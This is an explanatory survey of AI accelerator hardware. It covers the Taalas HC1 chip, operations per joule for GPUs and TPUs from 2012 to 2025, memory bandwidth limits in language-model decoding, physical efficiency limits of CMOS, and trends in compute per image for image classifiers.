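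LSTMs accounted for 29% of Google's TPU workload in 2016, but by 2020 none of the applications in Google's own breakdown was an LSTM. Other recurrent networks remained, and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, had taken a large share. Researchers introduced transformers in 2017, two years after the TPU went into service. A chip with circuits built around the internal steps of an LSTM would have lost its purpose, but a matrix multiplier also suits transformers.

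The HC1, a chip from the Canadian company Taalas that drew market attention in 2026, gives up almost all of this flexibility. It runs one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and has the model's 8 billion weights built into its circuits. Taalas reports a speed of over 17,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per second for a single user. To match that speed, a conventional chip would have to read every weight from memory for each token. At one byte per weight, this would require 136 trillion bytes per second, 4,000 times the bandwidth of the first TPU. The HC1 avoids these reads, so the sloping part of the roofline does not apply to its weights.

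Taalas said in February 2026 that the HC1 was 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and drew a tenth of the power, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). The comparison uses speed per user. The gap in total output should be much smaller with batching, as it was for EIE.

CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) explains that the owner of an HC1 can change how much text the model takes into account and can add small sets of extra weights to adjust its behaviour. Running a different model requires a different chip, and Taalas tries to make replacement cheap instead of making the chip flexible. CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and that the company says it takes about two months to prepare a new design for manufacture. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the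 HC1's model was still more than a year and a half old when Taalas announced the chip. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator. Taalas has planned a second chip for models of about 20 billion weights.

The chip maker AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that no single kind of chip suits every task, but that GPUs would keep most of the market because they can run new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

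## Operations per joule across chips, and how long the gains can last

Between 2012 and 2018, the peak operations per joule of Nvidia's data-centre cards rose about sevenfold in 32-bit floating point. Users who could switch to 8-bit integers gained a factor of 110. The extra gain came from using numbers with fewer bits and instructions that each start many operations, as Google's first TPU had also done. Peak efficiency has kept rising since then, but memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. When a chatbot writes an answer for a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while weights arrive from memory, and each operation takes far more energy than the datasheet figures imply.

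### Datasheet figures, 2012 to 2018

The efficiencies below assume peak speed and rated power.

| Chip | Year | Process | Number format | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Power (W) | Billion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (Kepler) | 2012 | 28 nm | 32-bit floating point | 3.95 | 235 | 17 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 32-bit floating point | 10.6 | 300 | 35 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 16-bit floating point | 21 | 300 | 70 |
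| P4 | 2016 | 16 nm | 8-bit integer | 22 | 75 | 293 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 32-bit floating point | 15.7 | 300 | 52 |
| V100, tensor cores | 2017 | 12 nm | 16-bit floating point | 125 | 300 | 417 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 16 nm | 16-bit floating point | 46 | 280 | 164 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 16 nm | 16-bit floating point | 123 | 450 | 273 |
| T4 | 2018 | 12 nm | 32-bit floating point | 8.1 | 70 | 116 |
| T4, tensor cores | 2018 | 12 nm | 16-bit floating point | 65 | 70 | 929 |
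| T4, tensor cores | 2018 | 12 nm | 8-bit integer | 130 | 70 | 1,857 |
| Xavier (embedded) | 2018 | 16 nm | 8-bit integer | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

The K20X's peak speed comes from a datasheet, NVIDIA (2013), and its power rating from NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (2013). Its manufacturing process comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K40*. The P100 and V100 figures come from a white paper, NVIDIA (2017), and the P4 figures from AIwire (2017). The T4's speeds come from its datasheet, NVIDIA (2019), and its manufacturing process from the reseller IT Creations. The TPU figures come from Google's paper on the TPU v4i.

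Xavier is a chip for cars and robots. *Scaling of Machine Learning*, a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2018), lists it at 30 trillion operations per second and 30 watts, or one trillion operations per joule, although the summary slide gives twice that efficiency. Dally also estimated that a car with 12 high-definition cameras, each feeding three networks, needs 338 trillion operations per second. At one trillion operations per joule, that would take 338 watts even if the chips always ran at peak speed.

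In 32-bit floating point, the V100 performs 3.1 times as many operations per joule as the K20X, a gain of about 28% a year. The T4 performs 6.9 times as many as the K20X, or 39% a year. The T4 and V100 come from the same generation of manufacturing, so the T4's lead must have other causes. One is its low power rating, since chips usually become more efficient when they run below top speed. NVIDIA gives the example of a V100 keeping 75% to 85% of its performance on 50% to 60% of its rated power, or 1.4 to 1.5 times the operations per joule. The T4 also has little circuitry for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use the V100 for.

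The comparison slightly favours the newer cards, because Nvidia calculates their peaks at a boosted clock speed. The K40, a close relative of the K20X, has a peak of 4.29 trillion operations per second at its normal clock and 5 trillion at its boosted clock.

Efficiency in 8-bit integer arithmetic rose 6.3-fold in two years, from the P4 to the T4. It rose 110-fold from the K20X in 32-bit floating point to the T4 in 8-bit integers, doubling about every ten months. A seller can therefore present the same hardware in very different ways. OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018), a set of Nvidia slides, lists the V100 as 1.5 times as fast as the P100 in 32-bit arithmetic, 6 times as fast for inference and 12 times as fast for training. The inference figure compares 16-bit speeds, and the training figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the V100 with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100.

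The TPU v2's ratings give fewer operations per joule than those of the first TPU, which give 1,227 billion 8-bit operations per joule. But the TPU v2 also trains networks, which requires floating-point numbers. Google's engineers chose a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits instead of the usual 11. A multiplier for it needs 64 one-bit products instead of 121, so it takes about half the area and energy. The TPU v3, made with the same process, has 2.7 times the peak speed of the v2 for 1.6 times the power. It has twice as many matrix units, but its chip is only 6% larger because the engineers had learned from the v2 how to lay the parts out.

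### How a tensor core spreads the cost of an instruction

A tensor core is a circuit that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third:

D = A × B + C

Each of the 16 numbers in D is the sum of four products and one number from C, so the whole calculation takes 64 multiply-accumulates. The core completes 64 of them per clock cycle. A and B hold 16-bit numbers, but the core can add up the products in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors small. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and a boosted clock of 1.53 GHz:

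640 cores × 64 multiply-accumulates × 2 operations × 1.53 billion cycles per second ≈ 125 trillion operations per second

If a processor performed the 64 multiply-accumulates with separate instructions, it would fetch 128 numbers from A and B. A tensor core needs only the 32 numbers in the two matrices and uses each four times. Nvidia's programming interface takes larger matrices, 16 × 16, which the hardware breaks into 4 × 4 pieces.

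The matrix instruction also spreads the fixed overhead of about 30 pJ per instruction over more operations. The arithmetic energies in the table come from Dally and are for a 45 nm process.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Overhead | Total per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four products, summed | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
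| 4 × 4 matrix multiply-add | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The arithmetic takes about the same energy per operation in every row. Nearly all of the 14-fold saving comes from the overhead, which falls from 15 pJ per operation to 0.2 pJ.

The gain on a complete card is smaller. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the V100's ordinary circuits reach about 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the tensor cores quadruple its peak speed at the same power rating. That rating also covers memory, leakage and everything else on the card.

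### What produced the 110-fold gain

The P4 and T4 make it possible to separate number format from tensor cores. The P4 has no tensor cores, and it performs four times as many 8-bit operations per second as 32-bit ones. The T4 has them, and its 8-bit speed is 16 times its 32-bit speed. The narrower format therefore accounts for a factor of four, and tensor cores for another four:

6.9 (32-bit gain) × 4 (number format) × 4 (tensor cores) ≈ 110

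The 6.9-fold gain in 32-bit arithmetic comes from better manufacturing, better circuit design and the T4's low power. Google's figures show the energy of arithmetic falling by a factor of two to four from 45 nm to 7 nm, so a factor of about two seems reasonable for the shorter step from 28 nm to 12 nm. Design also helped, since the M40 performs 1.3 times as many 32-bit operations per joule as its predecessor, the K40, although both use 28 nm technology. By this rough estimate, manufacturing contributed a factor of two and everything else a factor of 55.

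Nvidia's account is similar. In the 2023 talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally divided a 1,000-fold increase in speed per chip, from the K20X to the H100 of 2022, into four factors: 16 for number formats, 12.5 for complex instructions such as matrix multiplication, 2.5 for the manufacturing process and 2 for skipping zeros in the 2:4 pattern. The H100 draws three times as much power as the K20X, so its operations per joule rose about 340-fold, or 170-fold without the skipped zeros. Nvidia has some interest in crediting little of the gain to manufacturing, because its competitors can buy the same process. But the published speeds support the main point, that design contributed more than manufacturing, since number formats and tensor cores alone account for a factor of 16 by 2018.

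Dally expected further savings to come from moving less data. *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally* (Edwards, 2018) reports a method of storing weights on an exponential scale, so that shifts and additions replace multiplication. Dally put the energy for this arithmetic at 0.01 pJ per multiply-accumulate in a 16 nm process. The T4 uses about 1.1 pJ per multiply-accumulate at its 8-bit peak, about 100 times as much, so even arithmetic this efficient would leave most of a chip's energy use unchanged.

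### The long-run trend, and chips of 2025

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled about every two years. At 40% a year, efficiency would have risen 7.1-fold between the K20X and the T4. The T4's gain over the K20X in 32-bit arithmetic is almost exactly that, and its gain with number formats and tensor cores included is 16 times as large.

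As of October 2024, the most efficient chips for 16-bit matrix arithmetic were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, and Nvidia's H100, at 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI thought Nvidia's Blackwell series might do better, depending on its power consumption. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version, at a maximum of 1,400 watts. The figures below exclude skipped zeros.

| Chip | Year | Number format | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Power (W) | Billion operations per joule |
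|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 16-bit floating point | 989 | 700 | 1,410 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 16-bit floating point | 2,500 | 1,400 | 1,790 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 4-bit floating point | 15,000 | 1,400 | 10,700 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Blackwell Ultra is 4.3 times as efficient as the V100, which came out eight years earlier. That is a gain of about 20% a year. Blackwell Ultra is only 1.9 times as efficient as the small T4 from 2018. From the V100's 16-bit peak to Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak, the gain is 26-fold, or almost 50% a year. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from using fewer bits per number. This can't continue much longer, because numbers much shorter than 4 bits aren't useful for general computation.

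### Memory bandwidth and the gap below the peak

Epoch AI compiles its hardware data from datasheets, so its efficiency trend is based on peak speeds. Real workloads often run far below peak. The first TPU, for example, averaged 23% of its peak speed.

Sometimes multipliers go unused because of a matrix's shape. In Google's simulations of convolutional networks, one 256 × 256 array used 22% to 30% of its multipliers. Four 128 × 128 arrays, with the same number of multipliers, used 37% to 48%, so Google used the smaller size in the TPU v2 and v3. Even on large matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU well, NVIDIA measured the V100's tensor cores at just over nine times the speed of the P100, although their peak speed is 12 times as high.

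Memory bandwidth is a more general limit. From the K20X to the V100, peak speed rose 32-fold but bandwidth only 3.6-fold, from 250 to 900 billion bytes per second. Narrower number formats make up part of the difference, because the same bandwidth can then deliver more weights per second. The last column of the table gives each chip's ridge point, the number of multiply-accumulates it must perform per weight read from memory to reach peak speed. For a fully connected layer, this number is the batch size needed.

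| Chip and format | Bandwidth (billion bytes/s) | Weights read per second (billions) | Multiply-accumulates needed per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 32-bit | 250 | 63 | 32 |
| P100, 16-bit | 732 | 366 | 29 |
| V100, 16-bit | 900 | 450 | 139 |
| T4, 8-bit | 300 | 300 | 217 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 8,000 | 16,000 | 469 |

Better memory controllers made up part of the shortfall. In slides hosted by OLCF, the P100 achieves 76% of its rated bandwidth in a standard test and the V100 95%. Delivered bandwidth therefore rose by half, although rated bandwidth rose by less than a quarter.

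Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, find the same divergence when the number format stays the same. The speed of Nvidia's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The price of high-bandwidth memory, per unit of capacity or of bandwidth, rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025. Over roughly the same period the price of ordinary DRAM fell by about half, although all memory prices jumped in 2026.

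### Why a language model rereads its weights

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can use each weight for every token of the prompt, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

Each decoding step uses all the weights of a standard model. The V100 has about 36 megabytes of registers and cache, while a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. By the time the chip reaches the last layer, it has overwritten the first layer's weights, so it must fetch them again for the next token.

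Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research group, model the time per token as follows:

time per token = larger of (arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time between chips

memory time = (bytes of weights + bytes of stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth

The stored context, or KV cache, holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Their baseline chip resembles half of a Blackwell GPU. It reads 4 trillion bytes and performs up to 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With a 70-billion-weight model, one user and a short context, each token takes

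memory: 70 billion bytes ÷ 4 trillion bytes/s = 17.5 milliseconds

arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 2,250 trillion operations/s = 0.06 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are busy less than 0.4% of the time, so a chip with ten times as many would not generate the answer any faster.

Batching helps, as it did for the first TPU, but each user needs a separate KV cache. For Llama 3 405B, one user with a context of about 64,000 tokens needs a cache of 15.75 gigabytes. The caches for 32 such users take up 504 gigabytes, more than the model's 405 billion weights. Davies and colleagues calculate that a batch of 32 gives about 42 operations per byte for this model and 90 for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The baseline chip needs 560 operations per byte to reach its peak, so it would run at about 7% of peak on Llama 3 405B and 16% on DeepSeek-V3.

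Adding chips increases the total memory bandwidth but introduces another delay, because the chips have to combine their partial results. In the same study, using 16 times as many chips, 128 instead of 8, makes Llama 3 405B only nine times as fast for a single user, from 86 to 776 tokens per second. The chips exchange results three times in each of the model's 126 layers, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds. With 128 chips, these exchanges take 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds needed for each token.

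Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, reach the same conclusion as Nvidia's researchers. They say the main limits on decoding are memory and the delay in communication between chips, and they don't include faster arithmetic among their research priorities.

They first propose stacking flash memory the way high-bandwidth DRAM is stacked. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and deliver data equally fast, but flash is slow to respond and wears out with repeated writing. It would therefore suit weights, which don't change during inference, better than the KV cache. They also propose placing processors underneath a DRAM stack, which shortens the wires and cuts the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. They recommend networks designed for short delays, because decoding sends many small messages rather than the large ones sent in training.

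### What the peak figures leave out

According to the same paper, a stack of HBM4, the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Rubin, delivers 1,638 billion bytes per second at about 40 watts. That is 24 pJ per byte, or 3 pJ per bit, compared with 20 to 40 pJ per bit for the DRAM in Horowitz's table. A chip decoding for a single user performs only two operations with each weight it reads, so at 8 bits per weight, memory alone uses 12 pJ per operation. The whole H100 card uses 0.7 pJ per operation at its peak rate.

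*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy use of GPUs and TPUs at 10 to 100 pJ per operation for a whole system, compared with 0.1 to 5 pJ for the logic of one multiply-accumulate. The system figure also includes fetching operands, moving data, cooling, power conversion and idle hardware. Cooling and other building overheads multiply the total by only 1.1 to 1.5, so they account for little of the gap.

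An H100 drawing its full 700 watts would use 10 pJ per operation at 7% of its peak speed and 100 pJ at 0.7%. So 10 to 100 pJ is plausible for decoding in small batches, but too high for training, prefill and large batches, where the chip makes much better use of its arithmetic units. A figure for a modern accelerator's energy per operation can be wrong by a factor of ten or more if it is given without the workload.

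### How far conventional chips can still improve

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate the physical limit in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

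They give each quantity a range for a chip at the limit of the technology that performs 4-bit operations.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy to switch a transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

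A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch in any one cycle, so the low end of the transistor range is 30. The high end allows for control circuits and other overhead. The top of the capacitance range is the value for today's wires, and the bottom assumes a tenfold reduction, although capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007.

When every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. The researchers then drew random values from the ranges many times, and their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

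To compare this limit with the H100, they assume that energy grows with the square of a number's width, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times.

If operations per joule keep rising at Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, the central estimate of a 200-fold gain would be reached around 2038, 16 years after the H100's release. The lower and upper ends of the range would be reached around 2033 and 2043. At 20% a year, the rate of improvement from the V100 to Blackwell Ultra in 16-bit arithmetic, the 200-fold gain would take until about 2050.

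Real chips gain less from narrower numbers than the square rule implies. The T4 gains a factor of two, instead of four, each time its integer width halves, and Blackwell Ultra gains a factor of six, instead of 16, from 16 to 4 bits. Arithmetic circuits may shrink with the square of the width, but the wires and memories that carry the numbers shrink only in proportion to it. Compared directly at 4 bits, Blackwell Ultra and the estimated limit differ by a factor of 440.

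Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that one of today's most advanced transistors takes 30 to 50 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules to switch, and that reliable digital logic needs at least 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Switching energy could therefore fall by a factor of at most 75 to 125. This is a partial check on the range that Ho and colleagues give, because it covers only the transistors, and it agrees with the lower half of that range. Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that better digital switches would make future AI systems efficient enough, and favour analogue circuits that replace thousands of switching events with a few movements of charge.

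Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes analogue circuits, computing inside memory, optical connections and reversible computing, which would recover part of the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat. Any of these could in principle exceed the limit. But the model also counts only the short wires within an arithmetic circuit, not the much longer path to DRAM. A chip at the limit would use about 0.0002 pJ for each 4-bit operation, while reading a 4-bit weight from HBM4 takes 12 pJ. The 200-fold gain would therefore barely reduce the electricity used by a chatbot serving a single user unless memory improved as well.

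## Compute per inference: did hardware keep up with the models?

Between 2012 and 2018, the number of operations that the most accurate image classifiers needed per picture rose about 200-fold, while the number that server GPUs could perform per joule on such networks rose about sevenfold. Classifying a picture with the best network of 2018 therefore took roughly 30 times as much energy as with AlexNet in 2012. But small networks improved too, and by 2019 one that needed no more operations than AlexNet made fewer than half as many mistakes. Two analyses disagree on whether hardware kept up, largely because they look at different networks.

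### Operations per image, 2012 to 2018

The figures below come from a compilation by Desislavov and colleagues, who count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first choice is correct.

| Network | Date | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 61 | 1.4 | 56.5% |
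| VGG-19 | September 2014 | 144 | 39 | 72.4% |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | 60 | 23 | 77.0% |
| Inception-v4 | February 2016 | 43 | 25 | 80.0% |
| NASNet-A | July 2017 | 89 | 48 | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | December 2017 | 86 | 50 | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A, largest version | February 2018 | 469 | 208 | 83.9% |
| ResNeXt-101, largest version | May 2018 | 829 | 306 | 85.4% |

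From AlexNet to the largest ResNeXt-101, operations per image rose 215-fold, doubling about every nine months, but the growth was uneven. Operations rose 28-fold in the first two years, up to VGG-19. Over the next three years the highest count rose by only about a quarter, while the error rate fell from 28% to 17%. The highest count then rose sixfold in five months. The largest ResNeXt-101 was also trained on 940 million Instagram pictures, but extra training data doesn't change the number of operations a network needs per image.

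GoogLeNet came out in the same month as VGG-19. Its blocks run filters of several sizes side by side and join the results. It needed a thirteenth of VGG-19's operations and was 2.6 percentage points less accurate. Better design could therefore save as much computation as several years of growth had added.

### How depth, width and resolution set the cost

The number of multiply-accumulates in a convolutional layer is its number of weights multiplied by the number of positions where it applies them. AlexNet's third convolutional layer applies its 884,736 weights at 169 positions, for a total of 150 million.

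A designer can enlarge a network in three ways. Doubling the depth, or number of layers, doubles the operations. Doubling the width, or number of channels per layer, quadruples them, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Doubling the resolution, the height and width of the picture in pixels, also quadruples them, because there are four times as many positions. Together:

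operations ∝ depth × width² × resolution²

Desislavov and colleagues print this rule with plus signs, but they multiply the terms in their own calculations. The rule also fits the experiments of Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*. Their starting point was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that takes 8.2 billion operations per picture. With four times the depth it took 32.4 billion, with twice the width 29.4 billion, and with twice the resolution 32.8 billion. (Tan and Le count a multiply-accumulate once, so the numbers in their paper are half of these.)

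The number of weights in a network's convolutional layers depends on its depth and width but not on the resolution of its input. Desislavov and colleagues list a ResNeXt-101 with about 84 million weights at 31 billion operations and 79.6% accuracy. Tan and Le list a ResNeXt-101 with the same number of weights at 64 billion operations and 80.9%. Larger input images would explain the difference, since an image 320 pixels wide has about twice the area of one 224 pixels wide.

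The number of weights is an even poorer guide to the number of operations when the types of layer differ. AlexNet and ResNet-152 have almost the same number of weights, but ResNet-152 needs 16 times the operations, because most of AlexNet's weights are in fully connected layers, where each is used in one multiplication per input. The difference is larger still among the first applications of Google's TPU. MLP0 has 20 million weights and performs 20 million multiply-accumulates per input, while CNN0 has 8 million weights and performs 2.9 billion. These operation counts are calculated from the weights, batch sizes and operations per weight that Jouppi and colleagues give.

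Within a single type of network, the number of weights is a better guide to the number of operations needed per inference. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation between weights and operations of 0.77 for convolutional networks and 0.99 for transformers.

### The case that hardware was falling behind

In April 2018, a group centred on the University of Notre Dame argued that chips could not keep up with neural networks. The group was concerned with edge inference, which means running a network on the device that collects the data, such as a wearable sensor, a drone or a car. These devices may have to keep their data private or respond without waiting for a data centre, but they have little space and power.

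The group first compared operations per image with top-five error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses. This error fell by about 30% a year, from 16.4% for AlexNet to 3.08% for Inception-v4 in 2016. Operations per image rose from 1.4 billion to 38 billion with VGG-19, dropped with GoogLeNet, and then rose again.

The group compared this with performance density, the operations per second that a chip performs per square millimetre. For high-end GPUs, it stayed flat from 2011 to 2014 and then doubled with the move to a finer manufacturing process. It fell slightly with the 12 nm chips of 2017 because larger memories and faster connections took up more of the area. Specialised chips reached higher densities, but the group expected Moore's law to limit them too, and to end at around 5 nm. Larger chips would cost too much and use too much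 power for small devices.

The group also plotted the number of weights, a stand-in for memory accesses, against the energy efficiency of SRAM and DRAM. DRAM improved from 2012 to 2015, but the group wrote that smaller transistors no longer made it more efficient or denser after 2015. If networks need more weights and each read uses the same energy, the energy per picture rises. The group concluded that closing the gap would require smaller networks and new chip designs, such as systolic arrays and computing in or near memory.

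The operation counts of the leading networks support the group's main point, but the rest of its evidence is weaker. The figures showing a drop in GPU density in 2017 must leave out tensor cores. With them, the V100 has six times the 16-bit peak speed of the P100, so its density could have fallen only if the chip were more than six times as large. The number of weights did not rise steadily either. VGG-19 has 144 million, ResNet-152 has 60 million and Inception-v4 has 43 million, although each is more accurate than the one before.

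The error rates also don't match the operation counts. Tan and Le list Inception-v4 with a top-five error of 5.0% for one network making one pass over the picture. The group's 3.08% probably comes from averaging several passes or several networks, but its operation count is for a single pass. AlexNet's designers likewise averaged predictions for ten crops of each picture. The lowest error rates at both ends of the period therefore required several times as much computation as the group's chart shows.

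### Compact networks

The group's chart also included MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two networks from 2017 that broke the trend. Their designers wanted networks small enough for phones.

An ordinary convolutional filter looks for a pattern in space and combines all the input channels in the same step. MobileNet separates these jobs. It first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel on its own, and then combines the channels with filters that cover a single position. For a layer with 256 input and 384 output channels, the multiply-accumulates per position are

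ordinary: 3 × 3 × 256 × 384 = 884,736

separated: 3 × 3 × 256 + 256 × 384 = 100,608

MobileNet reached 70.6% accuracy with 1.14 billion operations, whereas VGG-16 had needed 31 billion to reach 71.6%.

Tan and Le went further by having a program search for a good small network. It scored each candidate on both accuracy and operations. The result, EfficientNet-B0, is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 (77.1% against 76.0%) with about a tenth of the operations. They then enlarged it in all three dimensions at once. For each doubling of the computing budget, they multiplied the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the resolution by 1.15:

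1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9

Increasing a network's depth, width and resolution together improves accuracy more than using the same computation to increase only one. When Tan and Le gave ResNet-50 about four times the computation, extra depth alone raised its accuracy to 78.1%, extra width to 77.7% and extra resolution to 77.5%. Increasing all three raised it to 78.8%.

As a result, the accuracy available for the price of one AlexNet pass rose quickly.

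| Network | Year | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.42 | 56.5% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 1.14 | 70.6% |
| MobileNetV2, wider version | 2018 | 1.18 | 74.7% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 79.1% |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 1.40 | 81.5% |

NoisyStudent-B1 is the same network as EfficientNet-B1, trained with 300 million additional images. The last 2.4 points of accuracy therefore required more training but no more compute per inference.

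The computation needed to match the accuracy of the leading networks also fell within about two years. NASNet-A needed 48 billion operations to reach 82.7% accuracy in July 2017, while EfficientNet-B4 reached 82.9% with 8.4 billion in May 2019.

### Joules per image

To account for improvements in hardware, Desislavov and colleagues divided each network's operations by the operations per joule of Nvidia GPUs when the network was released. They took the GPU figure from a trend line.

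For the newest cards, they looked up measured speeds instead of using the tensor cores' datasheet peaks. Image networks ran on average 2.27 times as fast on the V100 in mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit arithmetic, although the peak speeds differ by a factor of eight. They therefore estimate that the V100 performs 119 billion operations per joule, rather than the 417 billion its datasheet implies.

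The calculation also works with individual cards instead of the trend line. The 2012 K20X peaks at 16.8 billion operations per joule.

AlexNet on the K20X: 1.42 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 0.085 joules

largest ResNeXt-101 on the V100: 306 ÷ 119 ≈ 2.6 joules

EfficientNet-B1 on the V100: 1.40 ÷ 119 ≈ 0.012 joules

At 30 pictures a second, ResNeXt-101 would draw 77 watts, far more than a phone can sustain, while EfficientNet-B1 would draw only 0.35 watts. The T4, which Nvidia designed for inference, would reduce the two V100 figures by a further factor of 2.6.

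Among the image networks in the study, energy per image for the most accurate network of each year grew exponentially, though more slowly than operations. The trend line for energy per image across all the networks was almost flat. Desislavov and colleagues concluded that networks in general use could keep improving at nearly constant energy per inference, and that the main risk of higher consumption came from people using them more often. The revised version, *Trends in AI inference energy consumption* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023), again finds that energy grew much more slowly than earlier work had anticipated.

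The claim about general use is less certain than the one about the leading networks, because Desislavov and colleagues chose networks by citations and accuracy and had no data on which ones companies ran. In their flat line, a network that millions of phones use has the same weight as one that nobody deployed.

Among the most accurate models, small gains in accuracy required much more computation. EfficientNet-L2 reached 90.2% accuracy with 1,040 billion operations per picture. In 2021, the transformer ViT-G/14 reached 90.45% with 5,270 billion, about five times as many operations for a gain of a quarter of a percentage point.

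### Why the two analyses disagree

The Notre Dame group tracked the networks with the lowest error rates, and Desislavov and colleagues agree that the compute these needed per inference grew faster than hardware improved. The two groups disagree about other networks. EfficientNet, which provides some of the strongest evidence that networks can be accurate with little compute, appeared a year after the Notre Dame paper.

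The two analyses also measure different properties of a chip. The Notre Dame group looked at speed per unit of area, which matters for the price and size of a small device, while Desislavov and colleagues looked at operations per joule. A chip maker can improve energy efficiency without fitting more computation into each square millimetre, for instance by running the chip more slowly at a lower voltage. The 2021 study also assumes server GPUs working at full power on large batches, whereas a drone handles one picture at a time on a small chip.

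The most serious weakness of the 2021 estimates is that they apply the same operations per joule to every network of a given date. The study's appendix lists speeds measured on the V100, which is rated at 300 watts, with batches of 256 pictures. The table below gives the energy per picture implied by those speeds.

| Network on the V100 | Operations per image (billions) | Pictures per second | Joules per image, from measured speed | Joules per image, at 119 billion operations per joule |
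|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.2 | 3,382 | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.78 | 6,176 | 0.049 | 0.0066 |

The estimate is close for ResNet-50 but about seven times too low for EfficientNet-B0, which needs a tenth of ResNet-50's operations but runs less than twice as fast. Tan and Le found a smaller gap between operations and speed on an Intel processor, where EfficientNet-B1 needed a sixteenth of the operations of ResNet-152 and ran 5.7 times as fast.

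Compact networks save operations partly by giving up data reuse. In an ordinary convolution, hundreds of filters use each input value. When each channel has a single 3 × 3 filter, an input value is used in at most nine multiply-accumulates before the chip has to fetch another, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Tan and Le's search program counted operations instead of measuring time because they were not designing for a particular chip.

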